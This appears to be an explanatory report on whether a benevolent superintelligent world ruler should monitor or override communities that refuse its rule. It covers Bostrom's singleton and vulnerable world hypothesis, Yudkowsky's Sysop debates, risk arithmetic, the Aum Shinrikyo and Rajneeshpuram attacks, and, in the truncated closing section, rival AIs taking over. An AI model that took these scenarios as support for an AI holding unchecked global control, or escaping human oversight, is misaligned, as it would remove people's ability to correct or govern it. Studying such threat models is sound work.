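# Security risks from communities exempted from a superintelligent ruler

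## The ruler, the refusers and the security problem

A superintelligent AI is a machine far more capable than any human. One thought experiment about the long-term future supposes that such a machine governs the whole world well and with most people's support. Some communities still refuse its rule and stay outside it. They might build a weapon that kills people far beyond their borders, or a second AI that nobody can control. The governing AI would have to decide whether that danger entitles it to overrule their refusal.

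In this report, the ruler is the governing AI, and an enclave is a community that refuses the ruler's authority and lives wholly or partly outside it. The ruler is assumed to be benevolent. People have reason enough to flee a tyrant, but it is harder to judge a community that refuses a good government and may endanger others by doing so.

In economics, an externality is a harm or benefit to people who had no say in the decision that caused it, such as factory smoke that reaches the neighbours. An enclave produces a security externality when its existence makes people outside it safer or less safe.

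### The singleton

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined "singleton", the usual term for a world under one ruler. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005; published in a journal in 2006) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. In this definition, the agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

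The definition leaves open what the agency is and whether it is good. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a friendly superintelligent machine strong enough that no other entity could thwart its plans. It also doesn't have to run everything. It could contain an enormous variety of people and groups pursuing their own ends, as a liberal state does, and Bostrom thought a machine singleton might enforce a few background conditions so quietly that its inhabitants would hardly notice it day to day.

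A singleton can exempt people from its rule by holding back, but it remains a singleton only while it could still intervene. On Bostrom's account, a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within its reach, and several singletons could exist in the same universe only if they were too far apart to affect one another. The first of his two powers is an ability, which a ruler can have without using. A ruler that could stop a farming village from doing anything dangerous, but chooses to leave it alone, is therefore still a singleton. Granting the village its land is even a use of the second power. But once a nearby colony exists that could build something the ruler has no means of stopping, there is no longer a singleton, whatever the two sides have agreed.

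Bostrom's arguments for and against a singleton have opposite implications for exempt enclaves. He argued that a singleton could solve coordination problems that independent powers may never solve, such as arms races with new weapons. An enclave that armed itself would bring that problem back. But he also observed that when a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad with it. A failing state today has neighbours that may overtake it, invade it, take in its emigrants or set a better example, while a bad singleton has none. He suggested that a good singleton might deliberately keep a range of different societies alive to reduce this hazard. On that view, an enclave could make outsiders safer by serving as a reserve. However, a reserve is most valuable when it could survive or correct a failure of the ruler, and a community with that much independence is also the kind most able to do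 harm.

### The Sysop Scenario

Four years before Bostrom's note, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described such a ruler in some detail, including what would happen to people who wanted no part of it. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a book-length document for the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), Yudkowsky (2001) called it the Sysop, after the system operator who administers a computer network. The Sysop is a superintelligent AI that acts as a single underlying operating system for all the matter in the Solar System, and later for all of human space. In the glossary, he calls it "a living peace treaty with the power to enforce itself". It does whatever the inhabitants ask, including making them superintelligent, unless the request breaks a citizenship rule. For example, the rules forbid killing someone, taking more than one's share of the Solar System's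 resources, or upgrading a person against their will.

Yudkowsky came to the idea through Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which most of humanity lives as software in self-governing "polises" and a few biological humans remain on Earth. He complained that Egan never explains why everyone has become peaceful, when a single aggressor is enough to start a war. He worried that a long enough series of independent AIs would eventually include a hostile one, and that the rulers of a well-defended "evil polis" could torture their inhabitants with nobody able to intervene. A single operating system underneath every community would remove both dangers.

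In the transition he sketched, the first friendly superintelligence develops nanotechnology (machinery that works at the scale of molecules) by the quickest route available. It then builds the Sysop or turns itself into one, and the Sysop sweeps the Earth with microscopic machines. Every living person can then either upload, which means moving their mind onto a computer, and receive a six-billionth share of the Solar System, or stay behind on Old Earth. They can also stay for a while to think it over. Because the sweep comes before the offer, the ruler's machines already surround anyone who refuses.

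Yudkowsky called those who stay "pedestrians", a word he borrowed from an acquaintance who went by the name Debbie the Roboteer. A pedestrian keeps to human limits and twentieth-century technology although other choices are available. Pedestrians are slower and less sheltered than people in cars, but they have rights, and drivers may not run them over. He thought it fair for them to inherit the Earth if their share of humanity was at least as large as the Earth's share of the Solar System's mass. He did not work out the number, but the Earth holds about three millionths of that mass, so about 18,000 people out of six billion would be enough.

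However, Yudkowsky expected the Sysop to keep a presence on Old Earth, "utterly unobtrusive, one hopes, but still there", to prevent abuses such as somebody launching a polis of the torturing kind, trying to assimilate all the other refugees, or creating an AI capable of suffering on a home computer and tormenting it. In all three examples the victims are the refuge's own people or minds that its people have made. Yudkowsky dealt with protecting outsiders separately, in a footnote about an imagined resident who dislikes any appearance of interference. The Sysop could become invisible to him and let him do as he liked with his own matter, but if he tried to turn it into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house, he would get an error message. Yudkowsky conceded that the picture was childish, but offered it to show that an all-powerful system need not be meddlesome.

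The two jobs can justify very different amounts of intrusion. A ruler that protects only outsiders could ignore much of what happens inside an enclave, while one that also protects the inhabitants from each other has a reason to inspect every home computer.

### A prediction that its author withdrew

Yudkowsky was not proposing to build a Sysop. He wrote in *Creating Friendly AI* that the AI, not its programmers, would decide whether the scenario was a good idea, and would choose it only as a means and only if the facts favoured it. Among the facts that could count against it, he listed the possibility that people who simply hate Sysops would suffer more frustration under one than the victims of evil polises would suffer without one. He therefore treated the refusers' unhappiness as one factor to weigh against others, but did not give them a veto.

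Yudkowsky (2001) repeated the point that December in *Re: The Politics of Dancing*, a post to a mailing list of fellow futurists. He called the scenario "a *prediction*, not a *decision*", and said the first friendly superintelligence would settle whether the world needed anything of the kind. In another post to the list that day, he declared the scenario "junked". He had given up explaining it to readers who, he thought, could not help picturing a tribal chief who hands out favours, though he had not found an error in it.

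Yudkowsky (2004) later revised his account of what a friendly AI should aim for, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. In a subsequent essay, *What I Think, If Not Why*, he pictured a superintelligence that sets up better rules for the world, fades into the background and vanishes once nobody needs it. The blog post *The Sysop and the Cassandra* (2025) traces his views from the Sysop to his current campaign for a global ban on superintelligence. The Sysop scenario is still worth studying because he and his critics argued in some detail over what it would mean to refuse the Sysop.

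### Asking to leave

The sharpest of those arguments was in March 2001, when a correspondent asked how anyone could know or control what other people do with their computronium (matter arranged for computing). Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: How To Live In A Simulation*, answered that you own your computronium but control it through the Sysop's interface, which returns an error if you try to violate someone's rights. Gordon Worley (2001), in *Sysop vs. Liberty*, objected to this because the Sysop could still tell him no even if his own nanobots had made the computronium. He said he would rather live free and risk destruction than live safe in a cage.

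Yudkowsky's standing challenge to critics of this kind was to name one concrete thing that they should be able to do but that a Sysop would not let them do. Jim Fehlinger took up the challenge in *Re: Sysop vs. Liberty* (2001). He reasoned that the Sysop must be able to out-think any group of clients who might conspire against it if it is to stay in control. As the clients grow more capable, it must keep improving itself, perhaps for ever, which leaves a long time for something to go wrong. For his concrete examples, he asked whether a person could split off a universe of their own and leave the Sysop and everybody else irrevocably behind, whether two friends could do so together, and whether all the clients could unanimously agree to abandon the Sysop.

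Yudkowsky's answer (2001) came about two hours later and dealt mainly with the worry about drift. He wrote that a Sysop is a friendly superintelligence that has concluded that the scenario serves people best. It would drop that conclusion and stop being a Sysop under pressures strong enough to break the scenario, though he considered such pressures totally implausible. "And you can leave in your Eganic lifeboat, Sysop-free, if you wish", he added, even though torture and child abuse might then return to the universe, because by hypothesis the alternative was total extinction. He quoted Fehlinger's three questions but did not answer them separately. The only Sysop-free exit he described was from a system that had already failed. He did not directly address leaving a working Sysop, but the remark about torture suggests why he would have been reluctant to allow it.

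That reason concerns the emigrants themselves. The emigrants Fehlinger had in mind would pose no security risk to those they left behind, because their universe would have split off irrevocably. Bostrom's distant singletons likewise cannot harm each other. But an enclave on the same planet, or in the same solar system, could harm those outside it.

### What a community can refuse

Worley and Fehlinger were objecting to different things, and a community that says it refuses the ruler might mean any of four.

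A community might refuse the ruler's services, such as medicine, upgrades and uploading. Refusing them does not affect anyone outside the community. Yudkowsky always allowed for such refusals. In the post in which he abandoned the Sysop scenario, he wrote that a person could develop their mind without the Sysop's help, though he did not recommend it.

An enclave might refuse the ruler's laws. Worley's complaint was of this kind, since he denied that anyone else may forbid him a use of his own property. An enclave that makes its own laws may well ban murder and nerve gas too, but outsiders then depend on its courts and police to enforce the ban.

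A community can accept a ban on weapons and still object to being watched. Yudkowsky thought the fear of being watched was misplaced, because a mind with no interest in anyone's sex life leaves it as private, for practical purposes, as if nobody could see it. His argument is relevant to people who fear what a watcher will do, but some people object to the watching itself.

Finally, a community might refuse the ruler's physical reach, meaning its capacity to act inside the enclave at all, whether through machines in the soil or through an interface that can return an error. Fehlinger's traveller wants to be permanently out of reach. This is the refusal that Bostrom's definition cannot accommodate once the community is nearby and capable enough to be a threat.

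Relaxing one of these can increase the need for another. In *Re: Sysops and enlightened despots* (August 2001), Brian Atkins of the Singularity Institute defended the Sysop by comparing it to the United States Constitution, which prevents certain things without limiting what develops on top of it. He wrote that the Sysop would not restrict the handling of dangerous technologies, only their use against other people. This law is generous, but a laboratory that makes vaccines can often make pathogens too, so a ruler that permits the laboratory and forbids the misuse has to see what goes on inside and be able to intervene. A complete ban on laboratories would be far more oppressive but much easier to check from a distance.

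Two imaginary enclaves illustrate these differences. The low-technology enclave is a farming community that keeps to twentieth-century tools, much like Yudkowsky's pedestrians. It wants none of the ruler's services, prefers its own customs, and would rather not have sensors in its barns. The high-technology enclave is a colony with its own laboratories and computer chips, and it refuses all four things. The colony is probably the more dangerous of the two, but a limit of twentieth-century tools still allows nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky remarked that offence outran defence in that century, and that no shield of the time would withstand a direct hit by a nuclear weapon.

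The first question is whether an enclave can endanger people outside it. Anders Sandberg (2001), the Swedish researcher to whom Atkins was replying, wrote that the case for a Sysop hinges on two ideas he found debatable: that certain technologies are instantly and thoroughly devastating, and that the only way to handle them is to keep them in as few hands as possible. Bostrom later carefully set out the opposite fear in his vulnerable world hypothesis, which holds that at some level of technology devastation becomes extremely likely unless policing and global governance grow far stronger than they are today. If Sandberg's doubts are right, the ruler need not worry much about enclaves. If Bostrom's hypothesis is true, the second question is whether the danger justifies override, meaning monitoring, limits or force that the ruler imposes on an enclave against its will. Monitoring is the mildest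 of these, so the third question is how little of it would be enough. The fourth question, raised by the presence on Old Earth that Yudkowsky hoped nobody would notice, is whether a community that the ruler watches, however discreetly, is still exempt from its rule.

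## How a small community could endanger everyone

An enclave of a few thousand farmers, or even fifty thousand engineers, could not defeat the rest of humanity in an ordinary war. The fear of enclaves therefore rests on the claim that technology may one day let a handful of people do damage that used to require an army. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom's 2019 article in *Global Policy*, gives the fullest statement of this claim.

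### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares human creativity to pulling balls out of a giant urn, where each ball is an idea, discovery or invention. Most of the balls drawn so far are white, which means beneficial, and some are various shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that destroys the civilization that invents it, either invariably or by default. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than wise policy. If the urn contains a black ball, people who keep doing research will eventually draw it, and they cannot put it back.

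Bostrom's main illustration is an alternative history that he calls "easy nukes". A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are very hard to make. In the alternative history, the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, discovers that a bomb needs only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. He would want to keep this secret, but he could hardly persuade his colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why. If the government closed the physics departments, some of the students it turned away would guess the reason. If it confiscated all the glass, there would still be shards everywhere. In the version that Bostrom calls optimistic, nihilists, extortionists and people who just want to see what happens destroy many cities, and the survivors live under strict surveillance without glass or electricity.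 In the pessimistic version, society falls apart until nobody can build a bomb any more.

The astronomer Milan Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that Bostrom's urn is the wrong picture because it treats technological development as essentially random, when engineers build each technology out of neighbouring ones by steps they can explain. He would rather look into the urn, find the black balls and leave them there. He compares this to taking a broken-down car to a mechanic, who has a rough map of how the parts fit together, instead of replacing every part or asking the manufacturer to monitor them all.

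This is a fair criticism of the simple urn, but Bostrom had already modified it. Later in his article, he suggests that the balls might have textures that hint at their colour, and elastic bands between them, so that pulling one out drags others along. He also recommends slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, which makes sense only if people can partly tell them apart in advance. He and Ćirković disagree instead about how good the map could be. Ćirković answers those who think the task too complex by recalling experts who wrongly declared things impossible, such as a flight from New York to Paris. Those mistakes are a reason not to give up, but they are weak evidence that anyone will succeed.

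A good map would matter greatly to an enclave, because a ruler with one would know which few activities to worry about and could ignore the rest. Ćirković borrows an example from Karl Schroeder's novel *Lady of Mazes*, in which people live in communities of their choice and "tech locks" hold each community at its chosen level of technology. One community is allowed to crossbreed maize but not to splice genes. The low-technology enclave resembles these communities. However, the locks depend on a complete database of human technologies, which nobody has. A superintelligent ruler could probably get closer to one than human forecasters can.

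### What the hypothesis claims

Stated precisely, the vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will sooner or later give people capabilities with which civilization is extremely likely to be devastated, unless it "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". This condition is roughly the present state of the world, and Bostrom describes it by three features:

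1. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make serious crime by an individual or a small group virtually impossible, even when more than 99 per cent of the population strongly disapproves of the crime.
2. The world has no reliable way to solve its coordination problems when vital national security interests are at stake.
3. People's motives vary widely. Many people act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the apocalyptic residual.

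Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half lasting more than a decade. Today 15 per cent would be about 1.2 billion people. As a share of the population, that is more than double the toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu together. He deliberately set the threshold below extinction because he wanted to know when the danger would outweigh reasonable objections to mass surveillance and world government, and he thought a catastrophe well short of extinction would be enough.

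A capable ruler takes most of the world out of the semi-anarchic condition because it can police individuals and settle disputes between powers. An enclave outside its policing restores the first feature of that condition within its borders, and its residents may include some of the people described in the third. Whether the world as a whole has still "sufficiently" left the condition depends on how much harm those residents could do, which varies a good deal across Bostrom's four types of vulnerability.

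A Type-1 vulnerability, modeled on "easy nukes", is a technology so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual will almost certainly use it to cause devastation. A more destructive weapon can be harder to make and still count. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive, and the world might not be vulnerable in Bostrom's sense. If they could instead make a germ in that year that kills billions after one release, he expects civilization would probably fall within a few years.

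In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors can devastate civilization and have strong incentives to do so. Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which either side could escape retaliation by firing first and destroying the other's missiles. A farming village will never be that kind of military power, though a large and well-armed colony might. In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many people each do slight damage that adds up, as in a much worse version of global warming. A few small communities would add very little to the total. In a Type-0 vulnerability, responsible people adopt a technology with a hidden risk and could cause devastation by accident. Bostrom's example is a physics experiment that converts the planet into an exotic form of matter, though he says physicists consider the chance of this completely negligible. An enclave with large laboratories could have such an accident, but so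 could scientists living under the ruler.

Type-1 is the most relevant to enclaves because it is the only one of the four types in which a small group could carry out a deliberate attack without a powerful state's backing.

Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, and adds that it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. The physicist Michael Nielsen agrees that the question is worth asking, even without an answer. His *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) describes a rough opposite, the Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that even if humanity stays semi-anarchic, it is extremely unlikely ever to attain capabilities that make its own end nearly inevitable. Nielsen says he implicitly believed this for most of his life and now has doubts.

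Nielsen argues that a simple recipe for catastrophe could exist even if neither nature nor human carelessness has stumbled on it. Chance explores only a tiny fraction of the ways matter can be arranged, while people who understand matter can search on purpose. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Fire would be unknown there, and it would seem absurd until the inhabitants had learned a lot of chemistry. After that, any of them could set the planet's surface alight. The example is effective against one argument for the friendly view, that chance would already have found any such recipe, because it describes a vulnerable world whose people have every reason to feel safe. But it doesn't make Earth any more likely to be such a world.

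### The chance that an enclave contains a destroyer

Bostrom considers it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an apocalyptic residual that no threat of punishment could deter. This is a floor that he uses in a hypothetical case, and he cites no survey or crime statistics for it. It does at least allow a calculation. Let p be the chance that any one person is of this kind, and let N be the number of people in a community. If the residents are independent of one another, the chance that all of them are harmless is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times, and the chance P that at least one of them is dangerous is what remains:

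P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

| Community | Chance per person (p) | Chance of at least one (P) |
|---|---|---|
| A village of 500 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.05% |
| One enclave of 50,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 5% |
| 100 enclaves of 50,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 99% |
| One enclave of 50,000 | 1 in 100,000 | about 39% |

The last row assumes that separatists are ten times more likely to be dangerous than other people. They might be, if they left because they hated the world under the ruler. But they might equally be less dangerous than average, if they left to farm in peace, and Bostrom's argument doesn't establish which is true.

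These figures make a single enclave look fairly safe and a policy of allowing many look reckless, but they cover only the chance that an enclave contains a dangerous person, who may not be able to devastate the world. At one in a million, the world's eight billion people include about 8,000 members of the residual, and 100 enclaves with a total of five million residents include about five. Those five would have to kill some 240 million people each to reach Bostrom's threshold. If easy nukes existed and each of the five destroyed a city, the atrocity would be unprecedented but would not devastate civilization, which Bostrom assumes would take hundreds of bombers. A few small enclaves could endanger everyone only with a weapon that kills hundreds of millions in a single use, and the obvious candidate is a disease that spreads by itself.

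An exemption for fewer than one person in a thousand can carry far more than a thousandth of the risk. Bostrom points out that halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce the Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows even roughly how destructive the new technology would be, so a catastrophe could take one attacker, ten, or several thousand. Suppose that the number required is equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale between one and 8,000. Going from 8,000 potential attackers to one takes about thirteen halvings, and going from 8,000 to five takes between ten and eleven. A ruler that perfectly policed everyone except five potential attackers in the enclaves would therefore remove about four-fifths of the risk and leave about a fifth. The exact fraction depends on the assumed scale, but under other guesses too, the last few unpoliced people account for a disproportionate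 share of the risk.

The formula also leaves out much that would lower the danger. A person who would like to end civilization needs skill and tools, and most attempts at anything difficult fail. Suppose, for illustration, that one in a hundred such people has both, and that one attempt in ten succeeds. The chance per resident falls to one in a billion, and the chance that 100 enclaves produce a successful attack falls from 99 per cent to about half of one per cent. But motive and skill may not be independent, since someone who badly wants to do this has a reason to learn how.

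Residents' chances of becoming dangerous are also linked, because people who live together share leaders, beliefs and grievances, and can recruit or report one another. If dangerous people came in groups of twelve instead of singly, and the average number of dangerous people stayed the same, the chance that 100 enclaves contained any of them would drop from 99 per cent to about 34 per cent. However, twelve people working together can do things that one person acting alone could not.

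Ćirković adds that p can change. He warns against treating the apocalyptic residual as a fixed list of people, and he asks what experiences put somebody on the list. He proposes that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant part of the residual. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after the astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. He supports the proposal with the novel and with scholarship on totalitarian movements, but he has no data on actual attackers, so it's best to treat it as a conjecture. If he is right, a ruler that uses force against an enclave could make it more dangerous. For example, harsh treatment that made its people ten times as dangerous would raise the chance that it contained a destroyer from 5 to 39 per cent. Even a benevolent ruler could have this effect,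 because people who have already refused it may not distinguish it from a totalitarian one.

### Adding time

The population formula applies to a single moment, but an enclave might last for centuries and could do harm in any year. In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, the physician Sotos (2017) built a model that includes time. He was trying to explain why astronomers see no sign of other civilizations in a galaxy full of planets, and he suspected that biotechnology destroys them.

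His model has two quantities. E is the number of entities (individuals, groups or states) that control some means of ending civilization, and P is the chance per year that any one of them will use it. This P corresponds to the small p of the population formula, except that it is a yearly rate. If the entities act independently and the first use is always fatal, the chance that civilization is still there after y years is

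C(y) = (1 − P)^(Ey)

If each of E entities independently has a probability P of ending civilization in any given year, the chance that civilization survives Y years is (1 − P)^(E × Y). A thousand entities over one year therefore pose the same risk as one entity over a thousand years. When P is small, the chance that civilization has ended reaches 50 per cent after about 0.7 / (E × P) years.

Sotos estimates that about two people can end civilization today, the leaders of the United States and Russia. To show how fast that number could grow, he searched the medical database PubMed for scientific articles on genetic techniques over an eight-year period. He found more than 1.5 million author names, almost 180,000 of them on five or more articles. If a few innovations in biotechnology raised the number of people able to end civilization to 10,000, and each had a one in ten million chance of using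 that ability in any year, civilization would have a 1 per cent chance of ending within about ten years and an even chance within about 700.

If 100 people in a high-technology enclave could make such a weapon, each with the same yearly chance of one in ten million, the enclave's risk over a century is about 0.1 per cent. With 100 such enclaves, E is again 10,000 and the risk rises to nearly 10 per cent. For the low-technology enclave, E is zero unless someone there has a hidden laboratory.

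Sotos counts only entities that can both make the weapon and deliver it, which fixes one omission in the population formula. His other simplifications err in both directions. He assumes that the weapon never fails, which overstates the danger. But his baseline version also holds E constant, and he calculates that civilization would end considerably sooner if E grew. His evidence for E is thin, because publishing an article on genetics doesn't show that its author could build a weapon that nobody has yet described, and Sotos concedes that far fewer people actually engineer organisms. He has no evidence for P and uses values that he considers optimistic.

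He also notes that averages stop being useful when somebody acquires the skill in order to end civilization. That person has a P of one, so it makes no difference how harmless the other 9,999 people are. This supports Bostrom's worry about the last few unpoliced people. Two of his other remarks are more comforting. Since E counts only those who could overcome the existing defences, better defences reduce E directly. He would also model each inhabited planet as a separate civilization, because one attack is unlikely to kill people on all of them. At least for germs, this makes an enclave on Mars less worrying than the same enclave in Oregon.

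### Aum Shinrikyo

This arithmetic depends on guesses about what small groups would want and could do. But two closed communities in the late twentieth century made chemical or biological weapons, and investigators later learned a good deal about how they did it.

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese sect that grew out of a Tokyo yoga studio in the 1980s. In *Aum Shinrikyo*, Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012) reconstructed the sect's weapons programmes with the help of insiders. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the study, summarizes it in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* and says that the researchers interviewed leading members at length, some of them on death row.

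By 1995 the sect had about 10,000 members in Japan, about two dozen properties there, and offices in the United States, Germany and Russia. It was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had studied virology at doctoral level, and another senior member was a physician. The sect's leader, Shoko Asahara, at first predicted an apocalypse that his followers could avert. He later said that only they would survive it, and finally that they ought to bring it about. The last change seems to have followed the 1990 parliamentary elections, in which the sect won very few votes.

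The biological programme failed completely. In 1990 members drove around spraying what they took to be botulinum toxin near the parliament, an airport and two American naval bases, and in 1993 they spread what they took to be anthrax in Tokyo. As far as anyone knows, nobody fell ill, not even the members who accidentally exposed themselves. Bleek thinks that the sect most likely never had a dangerous strain of either bacterium, and that several other obstacles would have stopped it if it had.

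Aum succeeded only with the nerve agent sarin. Its attacks killed seven people in the town of Matsumoto in June 1994, and killed 13 and injured more than 5,500 in the Tokyo underground in March 1995, according to Jean Pascal Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. At the launch of the study's first edition, Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, explained that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel" that comes only with practice, whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe. His remarks are reported in *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), a news item from CNAS, the think tank that issued the study.

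The police had several chances to notice the sect's weapons programme. In the autumn of 1990 they arrested three of its leaders for buying land fraudulently, without knowing that the sect was building a chemical weapons plant on it. In 1993 neighbours of an Aum building complained about a foul smell and a jelly-like substance that had rained down on the area. The police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the attack on the underground. The warning time, meaning the interval between the first sign an observer could have detected and the harm itself, was more than four years, counting from the first spraying to the Matsumoto attack. The failed attacks left no victims to investigate, and the suspicion of land fraud gave the police no reason to look for nerve gas.

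Aum shows how badly the assumption of independence can fail. If one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, a group of 10,000 has about a 1 per cent chance of containing one. About a dozen members of Aum's inner circle carried out its crimes, while others staffed its weapons plants, often apparently without knowing the plants' purpose. It's hard to believe that a dozen members of the residual took up yoga in the same place by chance. Bleek instead describes a gradual process. In 1988 the leaders secretly disposed of the body of a follower who had drowned by accident. They then had a disillusioned friend of his killed, and later a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and baby son. Each crime made the next one easier and made it harder for those involved to leave. A ruler that screened an enclave's founding members and found no murderous intentions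 could still face a dangerous enclave ten years later.

### Rajneeshpuram

*The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack* (Turner, Marinconz and Shimp, 2025) describes the second community, Rajneeshpuram, a commune that followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh founded in rural Oregon in 1981. It stood on a 64,000-acre ranch and had about 2,500 permanent residents, with its own hospital, water supply and police force. It was almost an enclave, but Oregon's laws still applied to it and its residents voted in county elections.

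The commune was quarrelling with its neighbours over land use and wanted to win at least two of the three seats on the county's governing board. It first bused in more than 3,500 homeless people from across the country to register as voters, and its leaders also hoped to keep other voters at home by making them ill. In September 1984 members put salmonella in salad bars and other food at ten restaurants in The Dalles, a nearby city of about 10,500 people. The attack made 751 people ill and killed nobody, though a pregnant woman and her newborn child barely survived. It remains the largest biological attack in US history.

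The attack cost very little compared with Aum's programme. The commune had a medical corporation, headed by a licensed nurse, and bought everything it needed legally. Most of the corporation's employees did not know the project existed. The attack still did not achieve its purpose. The county clerk stopped the new voters from registering, the commune lost the election, and several attempts to contaminate the city's water supply failed.

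Doctors identified the bacterium within four days, but the authorities took about a year to establish who had spread it. *A large community outbreak of salmonellosis caused by intentional contamination* (1997) describes how epidemiologists investigated groups of patrons and employees and found no single food that explained the outbreak. Some residents of The Dalles told officials they suspected members of the commune, according to the CDC, the federal public health agency. But in November 1984 the investigators blamed restaurant workers for handling food improperly. When a congressman accused the commune in a speech the following February, critics called him paranoid and prejudiced. The truth came out only when the commune was collapsing for other reasons, as members confessed and investigators found the laboratory. Outbreaks of salmonella are common, and Turner and colleagues think that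 without the collapse, probably nobody would ever have discovered that this one was deliberate.

These people wanted to win a local election and go on living in Oregon afterwards, so they did not belong to Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, which covers those who would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. That category leaves out the much more common kind of person who will hurt the neighbours to win a quarrel. Such people are unlikely to release a plague that would kill them too, but one in a million is probably far too low a figure for harms short of devastation. The quarrel also fits Ćirković's conjecture to some extent, since the commune's worst behaviour came after a bomb attack on a hotel it owned in Portland and a series of legal defeats. But Oregon was hardly totalitarian, and the commune's leaders had been provoking their neighbours from early on.

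### How often communities turn to such weapons

Aum and Rajneeshpuram are famous because they were dangerous, so they cannot show how dangerous closed communities are in general. Estimating that would require knowing how many communes, sects and separatist settlements have existed and how many of them ever tried to make such a weapon. None of these studies gives the first number. Turner and colleagues cite a 2022 estimate that biological attacks make up 0.02 per cent of all terrorist attacks in history, but this is a share of attacks, not of communities. If only these two out of 1,000 comparable communities had used weapons of this kind, the rate would be 0.2 per cent. If there had been 10,000 communities, it would be a tenth of that. The true number of attackers may also be higher than two, since Rajneeshpuram's attack nearly went unnoticed.

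*A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) describes how, after the Tokyo attack, several senior American officials and political scientists predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon within five or ten years. No such attack occurred in that time. Turner and colleagues even quote the judgement that cults are the groups least suited to running a biological weapons programme, because of their "paranoid, fantasy-prone" thinking.

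The economist Robin Hanson draws a broader conclusion from such records in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2018 blog post responding to an early version of Bostrom's article. He writes that he has never seen a data series showing that guns, germs, hacking or the like are steadily making small groups more destructive, though many people in the technology world say they are. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claims that a person working alone today cannot kill more people than someone could 2,000 years ago. He also quotes Sandberg, who had doubted the case for a Sysop in 2001 and who reported in 2018 that he had found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do. Sandberg observed that heavier weapons kill more people but also need large support teams.

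Aum is good evidence for Hanson's side. It had thousands of members, millions of dollars and several years, and its two deadliest attacks killed 20 people between them. This counts against the claim that small groups are already close to being able to devastate civilization, but Bostrom does not make that claim, as Hanson acknowledges. A black ball could also appear without a gradual trend leading up to it. Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who knew a great deal about explosives, said that the atomic bomb would never go off. A chart of the power of bombs up to 1944 would have supported him. But this reply also weakens the hypothesis, because past data cannot support a claim about future technology that they could not refute. Useful evidence has to be about particular technologies, such as how much practical skill it still takes to grow a dangerous organism. The high-technology enclave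 is the kind of place that would have that skill.

Hanson also worries, citing the legal saying that bad cases make bad law, that one extreme but unlikely disaster can be used to argue for more government and another to argue for less. He doubts that anyone can weigh the two well. He also objects that Bostrom looks for new benefits of governance while saying almost nothing about its downsides. Bostrom admits the omission and says the downsides are already well known, though he does mention that a world government might go bad permanently. The difficulty of weighing such disasters remains where a superintelligent ruler already governs. An enclave might one day release a plague, and the ruler might go wrong when no independent community is left to oppose it, and both dangers are extreme and unlikely.

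## Whether an enclave could build a rival AI

An enclave with enough computers might build an AI that, unlike a plague, could take over the world. A rival AI is one that comes out of an enclave and could harm outsiders or contest the ruler's control. Its builders may not intend either outcome, because people who build a powerful AI may fail to control it.

### The ace of spades

In 2001 Yudkowsky defended the idea of a single ruler by imagining a solar system without one. Each new superintelligent AI would run its own polis, and people could live under whichever version of friendliness they liked. He compared creating these AIs to flipping through a deck of cards, where the ace of spades eventually turns up. The sequence might go like this: five good AIs, an "evil solipsist", three good ones, another solipsist, four good ones, and then an "evil aggressor". The solipsists presumably leave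 outsiders alone, whatever they do to their own inhabitants, but the aggressor devours everyone in the Solar System who isn't already protected by a superintelligence.

The argument assumes that many AIs will appear, each with an independent chance of being hostile, that nobody will correct anything between one AI and the next, and that a single hostile AI is enough to ruin everyone. All three assumptions look weaker once a ruler exists.

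Let q be the chance that a new AI is an aggressor, and n the number of communities that build one. If the chances are independent, the chance of at least one aggressor is 1 − (1 − q)^n, the same form as the earlier formula for dangerous residents. If q is 1 in 52, the chance of drawing one particular card from a deck, an aggressor becomes more likely than not by the 36th AI. But an aggressor never becomes certain, whereas someone drawing through a real deck must find the card by the 52nd draw. If q began at 1 per cent and halved with each new AI, because builders learned from earlier ones, the total chance would stay below 2 per cent however many AIs followed.

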